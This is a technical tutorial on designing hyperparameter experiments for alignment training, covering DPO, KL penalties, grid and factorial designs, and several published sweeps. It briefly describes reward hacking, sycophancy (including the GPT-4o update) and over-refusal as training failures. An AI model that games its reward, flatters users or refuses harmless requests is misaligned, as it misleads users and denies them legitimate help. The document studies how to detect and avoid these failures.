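# Designing experiments to map the hyperparameter landscape of alignment training

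## The hyperparameters of alignment training and what mapping them means

Alignment training is the stage after pretraining in which developers change which requests a language model answers or refuses, and how truthful and useful its answers are. Its hyperparameters are values that developers choose before this stage starts and that the model does not learn. Examples are the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights, and the share of safety examples in the training data. A complete set of these values is called a configuration.

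Some configurations produce a model that is both safe and useful. Others produce one that refuses harmless requests (over-refusal), flatters its users, or earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward calculation instead of doing the task (reward hacking). The lab can't predict the result from the configuration alone, so it has to train the model and test it. Full-size training is expensive, so the lab can try only a small part of the possible configurations. The design is the rule for choosing which ones to try.

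### How the three main kinds of training work

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model prompts with target answers and adjusts its weights to make those answers more probable. To make the model safer, developers mix ordinary instructions with harmful requests whose target answer is a refusal.

Preference optimisation works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has preferred one of the two. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

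$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference model (usually the starting model), and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The term $\Delta(y)$ is an answer's gain in log-probability over the reference. The loss falls as the preferred answer's gain increases relative to the rejected answer's. When $\beta$ is large, a small difference between the two gains brings the loss near zero, so the model stays close to the reference.

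In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI with InstructGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on human rankings for 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective:

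$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. If a lab scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately, $r$ is a weighted sum of the two scores, and the weights are also hyperparameters.

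| Training | Hyperparameter | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Learning rate | The model changes too slowly to finish learning | Updates become unstable; earlier abilities disappear |
| All three | Epochs (passes through the data) | The new behaviour is weak | The model overfits its training examples |
| Supervised | Share of safety examples | The model complies with harmful requests | Over-refusal |
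| Preference | DPO's $\beta$ | The model drifts and its general quality drops | The model learns little from the pairs |
| Reinforcement | KL coefficient | Reward hacking, or lost capability | Little improvement on the starting model |
| Reinforcement | Weight of the harmlessness reward | Helpful but harmful answers score well | Refusing becomes the safest way to score |

### What published sweeps add

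These are tendencies, and the published sweeps contain exceptions that matter to anyone planning runs.

The effect of the share of safety data depends heavily on which examples are used. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that about 5% refusal examples are often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. But in *DataRx* (2026), the result varied widely with the dataset. Fine-tuning on everyday tasks left Llama3-8B with an attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe answer) of 20.24%. Adding one safety example per hundred task examples, drawn at random from a dataset called Aegis, cut the rate to 7.50%. The same amount of data from another safety dataset, BeaverTails, raised it to 59.23%, and larger amounts made the models less safe still. Even with Aegis, adding more data sometimes gave worse results. The share of safety data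 is therefore a meaningful axis to map only once the lab has chosen a dataset.

DPO's $\beta$ mostly behaves as the table describes. *Antislop* (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to avoid 1,000 overused expressions. At $\beta = 1.0$, the model's writing quality fell by less than 1%, but it suppressed only 74.7% of the expressions. At lower values, quality dropped markedly. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports accuracy of 70.1% at $\beta = 0.01$ and 71.8% at 0.05, with the best result at 0.1. In the same sweep, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ was too slow for three epochs, and $5 \times 10^{-5}$ caused gradient spikes on refusal pairs.

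By contrast, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that neither learning rate nor $\beta$ made much difference on a paraphrase-detection task, probably because supervised training had already produced most of the improvement. It also attributes overly aggressive updates to a *large* $\beta$, which seems to contradict the table. The two can be reconciled because $\beta$ also multiplies the size of the update in the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive. A sensible range for $\beta$ also doesn't carry over from one project to the next. The DPO recipe for OLMo 3, an open model family, sets $\beta$ to 5.0, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). That is fifty times the value that worked best for the legal model.

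In reinforcement learning, drift is dangerous because a learned reward is only a proxy for what people want. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the proxy reward typically keeps rising while true quality falls, and that the problem worsens as the model leaves the range of outputs on which the reward model was accurate. A KL penalty keeps the model inside that range, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that it also limits how much the model can learn.

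*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured both sides of this trade-off. Its method rewards a model for confident answers, which in an already aligned model are mostly refusals of harmful requests. With a KL coefficient of $10^{-4}$, the model withstood 99.7% of jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around safety training) but lost 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark and 3.7 on a coding one. At $10^{-2}$, it withstood only 93.6%. At $10^{-3}$, it withstood 99.1% and kept its capabilities.

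Some labs now leave out the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large reasoning runs that train successfully without one, and argues that the penalty only limits the damage from a bad reward and doesn't fix the reward itself. Labs usually test KL coefficients spaced by factors of ten. That scale can't include zero, so a lab that wants to test training without the penalty must add zero as a separate case.

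There is less evidence on reward weights. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) varied a related quantity, the weight on the safety part of each update, from 0.5 to 100. Above 10, the safety gains became marginal while task accuracy kept falling. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) varied the prompts used during reinforcement learning. More safety prompts made the model safer and slightly raised over-refusal.

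The stages also build on one another. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) followed the instruction-following branch of OLMo 3 through its training. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the base model answered unsafely 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 3.0%, DPO raised it again, and the final reinforcement learning left it at 3.9%. A lab that tunes each stage separately may therefore undo one stage's gains in another.

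### Runs, responses and regions

A run is one training of a model under one configuration with one random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so the same configuration can give a different model with another seed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) repeated its training methods over five seeds for this reason. The legal sweep used a single seed. When its developers later trained their final model with three seeds, accuracy was 72.0 ± 0.6, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two configurations in the sweep could come from the seed rather than the configuration.

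A response is a quantity that the lab measures on the trained model, such as its unsafe-answer rate. Write $y_j(x, s)$ for response $j$ of the model from configuration $x$ and seed $s$. (From here on $x$ stands for a configuration, not a prompt.) The response surface is the average over seeds,

$$f_j(x) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[y_j(x, s)\right]$$

and it is this function, one for each response, that a map of the hyperparameter landscape tries to draw. Suppose every response is a rate that should stay low, and the lab sets a limit $L_j$ for each. The good region is the set of configurations with $f_j(x) \le L_j$ for every $j$. A failure region is a set of configurations where at least one safety response breaks its limit. A model that is safe but too weak at coding lies outside the good region without lying in a failure region.

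Hyperparameters often interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. For example, a high learning rate might do no harm under a strong KL penalty but a great deal of harm under a weak one. Without such interactions, the surfaces would be easy to learn.

### Why one response is not enough

A model that refuses everything gives no unsafe answers, and milder forms of this overcaution occur in practice. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Harmful answers became rarer as safety data was added, and 500 to 1,000 examples were enough to make a substantial difference. Capability benchmark scores hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.16% without safety data and 77.09% with 2,000 examples. These two measurements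 miss a drawback of using the most safety data. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

Alignment experiments therefore need at least three kinds of response variable: unsafe answers, over-refusal and capability. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measure the first two separately, as a false acceptance rate and a false rejection rate. Even two measures of safety can disagree when the judges scoring them make no errors. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored a small Llama model after each of five epochs. The model's harmfulness fell from the first epoch to the last, while its compliance rate on the same kind of requests rose overall. This is possible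 because a model can answer a dubious request without saying anything harmful.

How long to train also depends on the chosen response variable. Ouyang and colleagues found that their supervised models overfitted after one epoch, judged by held-out loss, but they trained for 16 epochs because human ratings kept improving.

A failure that nobody measures has no response surface, so it won't appear on the map however many runs the lab does. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right, is a good example. The study of sycophantic agreement mentioned above trained student models on neutral data with preference pairs from two teacher models. The students' sycophancy correlated with the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates, but somebody reading the neutral prompts would have had little reason to test for it. Saving the model from every run is a cheap partial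 remedy. When someone discovers a new kind of failure, the lab can test all the old models for it and add a surface to the map without any new training.

### Hyperparameter space and weight space

Research on alignment also describes a landscape of model weights, and the two are easy to confuse. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, took finished models, shifted their weights $\theta$ by chosen amounts along random directions, and tested each altered model on 80 harmful prompts. Up to a certain distance safety stayed as it was. Beyond that it collapsed almost like a step, whereas capability declined gradually. They named the flat area a "safety basin". *AsFT* (2025) later gave a formal definition: the set of bounded shifts $(\alpha, \beta)$ for which

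$$S(\theta + \alpha \hat{d}_1 + \beta \hat{d}_2) \le S_{\text{threshold}}$$

where $S$ is the attack success rate and $\hat{d}_1$ and $\hat{d}_2$ are the random directions. (This $\beta$ is a distance and has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.)

A point in weight space is a single model with billions of coordinates, while a point in hyperparameter space is a training recipe with only a handful. Running one recipe with several seeds produces several models. Mapping hyperparameter space also takes much more compute, because every new configuration requires a training run. Peng and colleagues used 20 steps along each axis in weight space, so a two-dimensional map needs about 400 altered models, none of which they had to train.

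A wide safety basin does not imply a wide region of good hyperparameters, because a slightly higher learning rate can move the weights a long way, and training does not move them in a random direction. In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) found basins along almost all random directions, but along the worst direction a very short step ruined every ability they tested. Fine-tuning falls somewhere between these two cases, depending on the data and the hyperparameters. The basins make it plausible that a small change of configuration could make a safe model unsafe, but finding out whether and where this happens requires measurements in hyperparameter space.

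### Finding the best configuration or finding where failures begin

A lab may want the single best configuration for training its next model, or it may want to know where failures begin, so that it can tell how much margin its usual recipe has when somebody changes the dataset or raises the learning rate. These aims call for different designs. A lab looking for the best configuration should leave a bad area as soon as the results reveal it, because the search succeeds or fails only on the configuration finally picked. To find the edge of a failure region, the lab should run more experiments where a response is close to its limit, and judge the search by how much of the space it labels correctly.

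The KL sweep by Shen and colleagues illustrates both goals. Someone looking for the best setting already has a good answer in $10^{-3}$ and would put any further runs near it. Someone who wants to know where capability starts to suffer would put them between $10^{-4}$, where capability had dropped, and $5 \times 10^{-4}$, the low end of the range the team recommends, though most of those runs would not help find the best setting.

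### An invented example with 64 runs

The following invented example is used to compare designs on equal terms. A lab varies five hyperparameters: the learning rate, the KL coefficient, the share of safety data, the weight of the harmlessness reward and the number of epochs. The lab scales each one so that 0 is the lowest value it would consider and 1 is the highest. The scale is logarithmic for the learning rate, so if the learning rate ranges from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, then 0.5 stands for $10^{-5}$, and a band of width 0.2 covers a factor of about 2.5. The lab can do at most 64 runs.

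This space contains two failure regions, pockets A and B. A run falls in pocket A when two particular hyperparameters each lie within a band of width 0.2, whatever the values of the other three, so the pocket fills $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, or 4%, of the space. A run falls in pocket B when three particular hyperparameters each lie within such a band, so that pocket fills $0.2^3 = 0.008$, or 0.8%. The lab doesn't know which hyperparameters define the pockets or where the bands are. In the simplest version, every run inside a pocket fails its safety test and every run outside both pockets passes.

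Both pockets are pure interactions. When one hyperparameter is in its band for pocket A, only one in five configurations fails, because the second hyperparameter has to be in its band too. For pocket B, the figure is one in twenty-five. A lab that only wants a good configuration can mostly ignore the pockets, since at least 95% of the space is free of both, though the configuration it chooses may turn out to be right next to one. If the lab wants to know where its training goes wrong, finding the pockets is the purpose of the 64 runs.

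## Grids and changing one hyperparameter at a time

Most developers who tune alignment training start from a recipe that already works. They try several values of one hyperparameter, hold the rest fixed and keep the value that scores best. When they suspect that two or three hyperparameters interact, they run a grid search, which tries every combination of a few values of each.

The paraphrase study, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, changed one hyperparameter at a time. It swept DPO's learning rate with $\beta$ fixed at 0.2, then fixed the learning rate at the best value and swept $\beta$. The best $\beta$ was also 0.2, so all later experiments used that value.

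### The case for starting from a recipe that works

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide based largely on the training of the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, argues for starting from a proven recipe. Such a recipe builds on thousands of experiments by other teams, who have already found its failure modes and fixed its instabilities. A lab that starts from scratch has to rediscover all of that. The guide advises testing one promising change against the baseline, adopting it if it helps, and testing the next change against the new baseline. If a lab changes several things at once and the score rises, it won't know which change was responsible.

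Hugging Face accepts that the parts of a recipe often interact, but it says no lab has the compute to explore every interaction, and it warns against exhaustive grids. Even without such grids, experiments can take a lot of compute. The SmolLM3 team ran more than 100 ablations (test runs that change one part of the recipe), and those for pretraining and mid-training took 115,200 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main pretraining run.

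Sweeps also have practical advantages. No run depends on another's result, so a cluster can do them all at once, and a crashed run can be repeated on its own. Another lab can check a single row of the results table or add a new one. The engineers running the sweep don't need a statistical model to read the result, and they can apply their experience directly when they choose the baseline and range.

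In safety work, a one-at-a-time sweep also measures how far each setting can move from the lab's usual recipe before something breaks. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) does something close to this for a method that gradually prunes safety-critical neurons during fine-tuning. In ablations on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it changes one component at a time and reports attack success, over-refusal and utility side by side. Longer fine-tuning made both over-refusal and utility worse.

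### How open labs tune

Labs that publish their recipes mostly tune one or two hyperparameters at each stage. For DPO, *Olmo 3* (2025) kept everything else fixed and swept the learning rate and the number of preference pairs, because performance rose to a peak that depended on the task and then fell. The final learning rates were $8 \times 10^{-8}$ for the 7B reasoning model and $10^{-6}$ for the 7B instruction-following model, a 12.5-fold difference between two models of the same size and family. Both used the $\beta$ of 5 mentioned earlier, which isn't on the same scale as the legal model's 0.1 because Olmo 3's loss divides each answer's log-probability gain by the answer's length.

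*Tulu 3* (2024) compared learning rates for its 70B model on two mixtures of preference data. The better value was $2 \times 10^{-7}$ or $5 \times 10^{-7}$, depending on the mixture, and the team chose $2 \times 10^{-7}$. For reinforcement learning, it listed four KL coefficients to try in each setting, all between 0.01 and 0.1.

The SmolLM3 team swept three hyperparameters of preference optimisation: the learning rate from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$, $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.99, and the number of preference pairs from 2,000 to 340,000. The number of pairs made little difference. The learning rate mattered more, and values about ten times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning improved the model both with and without extended reasoning. Hugging Face now recommends searching learning rates 5 to 20 times smaller than the supervised one. Expert knowledge in the field usually accumulates this way,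 with teams basing their starting ranges on earlier teams' sweeps.

A range that works well on one dataset can still fail on another. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with the same nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, then repeated the grid with a different preference dataset. For the 8B and 14B models, the best combination on the first dataset was the worst on the second. They recommend treating a borrowed configuration as the starting point for a small new search.

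### How a one-at-a-time search gets stuck

The main technical objection to changing one hyperparameter at a time is that it can stop at a setting which no single change improves, although a joint change would. The technical report on the Swiss AI Initiative's open models, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), contains a grid that shows this happening. The team trained an 8B model with length-normalised DPO, the variant that OLMo 3 uses, and recorded the gain in average benchmark score over the supervised model, in points:

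| $\beta$ | Learning rate $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-7}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.2 | +1.6 | no gain | no gain |
| 2.5 | 0.0 | +3.2 | no gain | no gain |
| 5 | no gain | +4.1 | +2.5 | no gain |
| 25 | 0.0 | +3.5 | +5.1 | +5.5 |
| 50 (added later) | not listed | +2.6 | +3.8 | +4.4 |
| 100 (added later) | not listed | +1.5 | +2.5 | +3.2 |

Suppose a lab starts at $\beta = 5$ and sweeps the learning rate. It picks $10^{-7}$, which gains 4.1 points. It then sweeps $\beta$ at that learning rate, finds that 5 is already the best value, and stops. The best configuration in the table gains 5.5 points, but reaching it from there requires raising both hyperparameters together, because a high learning rate only works with a large $\beta$. The lab also misses this configuration if it starts from $\beta = 0.5$ or $2.5$, but finds it in the first sweep if it starts from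 $\beta = 25$. In this example, the outcome therefore depends on the initial choice of $\beta$.

The result is 1.4 points worse, which many labs would accept to save compute. A missed interaction can do more harm when it affects safety, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

The full table also lets readers choose a configuration that suits their own priorities. On ToxiGen, a test of whether a model recognises toxic statements, the supervised model scored 78.5%, while the configuration with the best average scored 73.2%. At $\beta = 50$ and the same learning rate, the average gain was 1.1 points smaller but the ToxiGen score was 78.2%, so a lab that cares most about ToxiGen could reasonably choose that configuration. In the team's separate 60-run grid with the standard DPO loss, the ten configurations with the highest averages all scored below the supervised model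 on ToxiGen, some by more than 20 points.

### What a grid costs

A grid with $L$ levels (values) of each of $k$ hyperparameters needs

$$N_{\text{grid}} = L^k$$

runs, or the product of the numbers of levels if these differ. Changing one hyperparameter at a time from a shared baseline needs

$$N_{\text{one at a time}} = 1 + k(L-1)$$

With four levels per hyperparameter, a full grid over three hyperparameters takes 64 runs, while changing one at a time from a shared baseline takes 10. With five hyperparameters, the grid takes 1,024 runs and changing one at a time takes 16. Repeating every configuration with three seeds triples the number of runs. Published grids therefore rarely vary more than three hyperparameters, and the larger grids come from projects where a single run takes little compute.

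### A safety grid with 108 configurations

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, ran one of the largest published grids for safety training. They were building a compact safety dataset and needed training settings that would neither underfit nor overfit about 1,200 examples. They started with an 8B Llama model that could follow instructions but had no safety training, and fine-tuned it on 1,200 harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, whose answers often open with stock refusals that are easy to detect.

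The grid crossed six learning rates ($1, 2, 5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $1, 2, 5 \times 10^{-5}$), one to three epochs, and six batch sizes from 1 to 32 examples per GPU, for $6 \times 3 \times 6 = 108$ configurations. With eight GPUs, each update used between 8 and 256 examples, so one epoch took 150 updates at the smallest batch size and about five at the largest.

They measured the unsafe-answer rate on two benchmarks, SALAD-Bench and S-Eval, using both plain harmful requests and jailbreak versions, with a classifier judging the answers. For over-refusal, they gave the model the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest and counted answers that matched a list of refusal phrases such as "I cannot". They then combined the unsafe rate $u$ and the over-refusal rate $o$ into one score:

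$$F_1 = \frac{2(1-u)(1-o)}{(1-u)+(1-o)}$$

This score is high only when both rates are low. The best configuration had a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, one example per GPU and two epochs.

That configuration has the lowest learning rate and the smallest batch size in the grid, so the true optimum may lie outside it. The batch size couldn't go below one example per GPU on this hardware set-up, but the team could have tried a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Li and colleagues describe performance as consistently good across the configurations they scored, so a lower rate might have gained little. The map is still incomplete, though, because the grid doesn't show how low the learning rate can go before the model stops learning to refuse.

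The grid has a bigger gap at the other end. The team measured over-refusal for only 60 of the 108 configurations, covering the four lowest learning rates and five of the six batch sizes. The missing 48 include all 36 configurations at the two highest learning rates. For those 36, the team measured only the unsafe rate, so it is unclear whether they belong to the good region.

### Searching for the data mixture in stages

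Li and colleagues then kept the training settings fixed and searched in two stages for the right amounts of two kinds of data: harmful requests with safe answers, and harmless but harmful-looking requests with helpful answers.

First they used safety data alone, in seven amounts from 600 to 1,800 examples. The unsafe rate fell from 2.75% at 600 examples to 0.85% at 1,200, then only slightly further, to 0.70% at 1,800. Over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%. They kept 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 and crossed them with five amounts of over-refusal data, from 600 to 1,400 examples. They chose the mixture with 1,200 examples of each kind, which had an unsafe rate of 1.10% and reduced over-refusal to 1.40%.

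The two stages took $7 + 3 \times 5 = 22$ runs, while a full seven-by-five grid would have taken 35. This saving relies on the best amount of safety data staying roughly the same once over-refusal data is added, which the second stage tests only between 1,000 and 1,400 examples. Some differences are also tiny. Raising the over-refusal data from 1,200 to 1,400 examples moved the over-refusal rate from 1.40% to 1.80%, which is two more refusals among 500 validation prompts.

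For the final dataset of 2,400 examples, the team tuned the training settings again and ended with four examples per GPU and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, ten times the best rate from the grid. The grid's 108 runs had all used one dataset of 1,200 harmful requests, and their result did not hold after the team doubled the data and changed its content.

Li and colleagues used these final settings for every dataset they compared with their own, including one with 262,000 examples. Holding the settings fixed follows the one-change rule and isolates the effect of the data. But it also favours the dataset they tuned the settings on, and the reversal that Mahadik and colleagues observed suggests that this advantage could be large.

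### What to do when the best value is at the edge

If the best value lies at the edge of a grid, the remedy is to extend the grid. *Apertus 1.5* first got its best score with a $\beta$ of 25, the largest value in its grid, so it added 50 and 100, and the score fell. The best learning rate was also the highest in that grid. *Apertus 1.5* later tried a rate five times higher on a newer checkpoint, and the averages changed by at most 0.1 points.

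Mahadik and colleagues give the same advice and point out where their own grid falls short. On their main dataset, the best overall configuration at all five model sizes had $\beta = 0.01$, the lowest value tested. They describe such results as preferences within the tested grid, not as optima. Choosing the range carefully matters because the worst configurations were worse than no DPO at all. For the 4B model, the best and worst configurations were about 295 points apart in Elo, a rating based on pairwise comparisons of answers, while DPO's total gain over the supervised model was 176 points.

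### The 64-run example

In the invented example, 64 runs cover every combination of four levels for each of three hyperparameters, since $4^3 = 64$. The other two hyperparameters stay at fixed values. Suppose first that, by luck, pocket A depends on two of the three hyperparameters the lab varies.

A run lands in the pocket if each of the two bands contains one of the grid's levels. Each band runs from $a$ to $a + 0.2$, where $a$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

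With levels at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the band contains 1/3 when $a$ lies between 0.133 and 0.333, and it contains 2/3 when $a$ lies between 0.467 and 0.667. The end levels don't change the probability, because a band reaches 0 or 1 only if it sits exactly against the edge. The chance that one band contains a level is therefore $(0.2 + 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5$. The chance that both bands do is $0.5^2 = 0.25$, so the grid misses pocket A in 75% of placements.

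The lab can do much better by dividing each range into four equal cells and putting the levels at their centres: 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The two inner levels again each cover a stretch of 0.2 in $a$. The outer levels now cover 0.125 each, because $a$ can't go below 0 or above 0.8. This gives

$$\frac{0.125 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.125}{0.8} = 0.8125, \qquad 1 - 0.8125^2 \approx 0.34$$

The grid now misses pocket A in about 34% of placements, with the same number of runs. When it hits, exactly four runs fail, one for each level of the third hyperparameter. All four share the same values of the other two, so a reader can see from the table which pair is responsible. But because each pair is repeated four times, the 64 runs test only 16 different pairs of values for the two hyperparameters that matter.

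The lab doesn't know which hyperparameters define the pocket, however. If it picks its three at random from the five, both of the relevant ones are among them only three times in ten. Suppose it fixes the other two at 0.5, a value that a given band contains with probability $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. The chance of hitting pocket A is then

$$0.3 \times 0.8125^2 + 0.6 \times 0.8125 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.25^2 \approx 0.33$$

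The three terms cover the cases where the grid varies both, one or neither of the relevant hyperparameters. The miss rate rises to about 67%.

Changing one hyperparameter at a time does surprisingly well compared with the grid. Suppose a lab starts from a recipe with all five values at 0.5 and tries 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 for each in turn, which takes only 21 runs, including the recipe itself. These levels are close enough together that every band contains at least one of them or the recipe's own value. The sweep therefore hits pocket A whenever the recipe already lies in at least one of its two bands, which happens with probability $1 - 0.75^2 \approx 0.44$. That beats the 64-run grid, because the sweep covers all five hyperparameters. The 44% includes a 6% chance that the recipe itself is in the pocket, which the lab would notice at once. To hit pocket B, the recipe must already lie in at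 least two of the three bands, which has a probability of about 16%, compared with 17% for the grid with centred levels.

In the remaining 56% of placements, the recipe lies outside both of pocket A's bands. Using the other 43 runs for finer steps along the same five lines wouldn't help, because none of those lines passes through the pocket. The lab has to change two hyperparameters at once to find it.

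## Factorial experiments and response surfaces

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's view of what happened.

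OpenAI often tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them in one model. One such update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes as a whole weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

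OpenAI published no figures for the separate changes, so the sycophancy rates in this table are invented:

| | Old data | Fresher data |
|---|---|---|
| Without the ratings reward | 10% | 11% |
| With the ratings reward | 12% | 30% |

A lab that tests one change at a time sees only 10%, 11% and 12%. It would expect about 13% from the two changes together, so if its limit is 15% it would approve both without running the fourth cell, the only one that shows the problem.

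OpenAI's diagnosis is tentative and doesn't establish that the changes interacted. Several small increases in sycophancy could instead have added up to too much. OpenAI also did evaluate the combined model before launch. The offline tests and the trial with a small number of users looked good, and some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch evaluation tracked sycophancy. Training the model in the fourth cell therefore helps only if the lab measures the right response on it.

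In the opposite case, two changes look bad separately but good together. This happened in the Apertus 1.5 grid from the previous section, where $\beta$ and the learning rate had to rise together. Four runs in a two-by-two table are enough to detect this.

### Main effects and interactions

The classical statistical approach is to vary all the hyperparameters together under a plan that keeps their effects separable. Statisticians developed such plans for farm trials and chemical plants, and they called the things they varied factors. In *Filtration-Based Orthogonalized Moment Aberration for General Treatment Designs with Structured Experimental Units*, Chang, Lien and Lee (2026) treat the hyperparameters of a training algorithm as factors.

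A two-level factorial gives each hyperparameter a low value, coded $-1$, and a high value, coded $+1$, and runs every combination. With $k$ hyperparameters that takes $2^k$ runs. The main effect of a hyperparameter is the average response at its high value minus the average at its low value. In the invented table, the main effect of the ratings reward is

$$\frac{12 + 30}{2} - \frac{10 + 11}{2} = 10.5$$

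points, and the main effect of fresher data is $(11+30)/2 - (10+12)/2 = 9.5$ points. The interaction is half the difference between the effect of the ratings reward with fresher data and its effect with old data:

$$\frac{(30 - 11) - (12 - 10)}{2} = 8.5$$

If the two changes simply added up, the interaction would be zero. One formula covers all of these calculations. For any hyperparameter or product of hyperparameters $A$,

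$$\hat e_A = \frac{2}{N} \sum_{r=1}^{N} z_{A,r}\, y_r$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $y_r$ is the response in run $r$, and $z_{A,r}$ is the code of the hyperparameter in that run. For an interaction, $z_{A,r}$ is the product of the codes involved.

A main effect can mislead when there is a large interaction. In an eight-run example with three variables from Box and Hunter (1961), *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, the first variable has a main effect of 3.0. However, it raises the response by 6 when the third variable is low and has no effect when the third variable is high, which gives an interaction of $-3.0$ between the two.

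### Why every run counts towards every effect

A factorial experiment avoids the problem Hugging Face raised with changing several things at once, which was that the lab won't know which change was responsible. Each hyperparameter is high in half the runs and low in the other half, and the other hyperparameters are balanced within each half, so their main effects cancel when the lab compares the two halves.

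The balance also makes the estimates more precise. If the results of single runs vary by chance with variance $\sigma^2$, each effect estimated from a factorial of $N$ runs has variance $4\sigma^2/N$, as Box and Hunter show. With 16 runs that is $\sigma^2/4$. To estimate five effects equally precisely by changing one hyperparameter at a time, a lab would need eight runs at the baseline and eight at each of the five changed settings, or 48 in all, and it still wouldn't learn anything about interactions.

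How much that matters depends on how large interactions are in practice, and there is little evidence from alignment training. *ExaTune* (2026) defines the strength of an interaction as the share of the variation in the results that two hyperparameters explain jointly, minus the shares that each explains alone. In the invented table, this is about 26%. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) analyzed real pretraining runs that varied the mixing ratio of two languages and two other hyperparameters. Main effects explained 84% of the variation for a model with 380 million parameters but only 12% for one with 1.43 billion. In the larger model, interactions between pairs explained about half of the variation, which leaves more than a third for the three-way interaction and noise. These runs measured pretraining loss rather than a safety response, but the result weakens the assumption that a lab can tune its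 hyperparameters separately.

### Running only part of the factorial

A full two-level factorial over five hyperparameters takes 32 runs and yields estimates of 31 effects. Many of these are interactions among three or more hyperparameters, which are often negligible when the response varies smoothly. A fractional factorial uses only some of the runs, so it cannot separate these higher-order interactions from simpler effects.

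Box and Hunter illustrate this with four variables in eight runs. They write out all eight combinations of the first three, then set the fourth to the product of their codes, $x_4 = x_1x_2x_3$. Any code squared is 1, so multiplying both sides by $x_4$ gives $x_1x_2x_3x_4 = 1$ in every run, and therefore $x_1x_2 = x_3x_4$. The interaction of variables 1 and 2 thus has the same column of codes as the interaction of variables 3 and 4, so the experiment can only estimate the sum of the two interactions. Statisticians call effects that share a column aliases.

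In the numerical example, this sum is $-1.6$. Running the eight omitted combinations gives the difference between the same two interactions, 0.8. Solving the two equations gives $-0.4$ for the interaction between variables 1 and 2 and $-1.2$ for the interaction between variables 3 and 4. The extra runs mattered less for the main effects. The estimated effect of variable 1 was 5.4 from the first eight runs and 5.6 from all 16.

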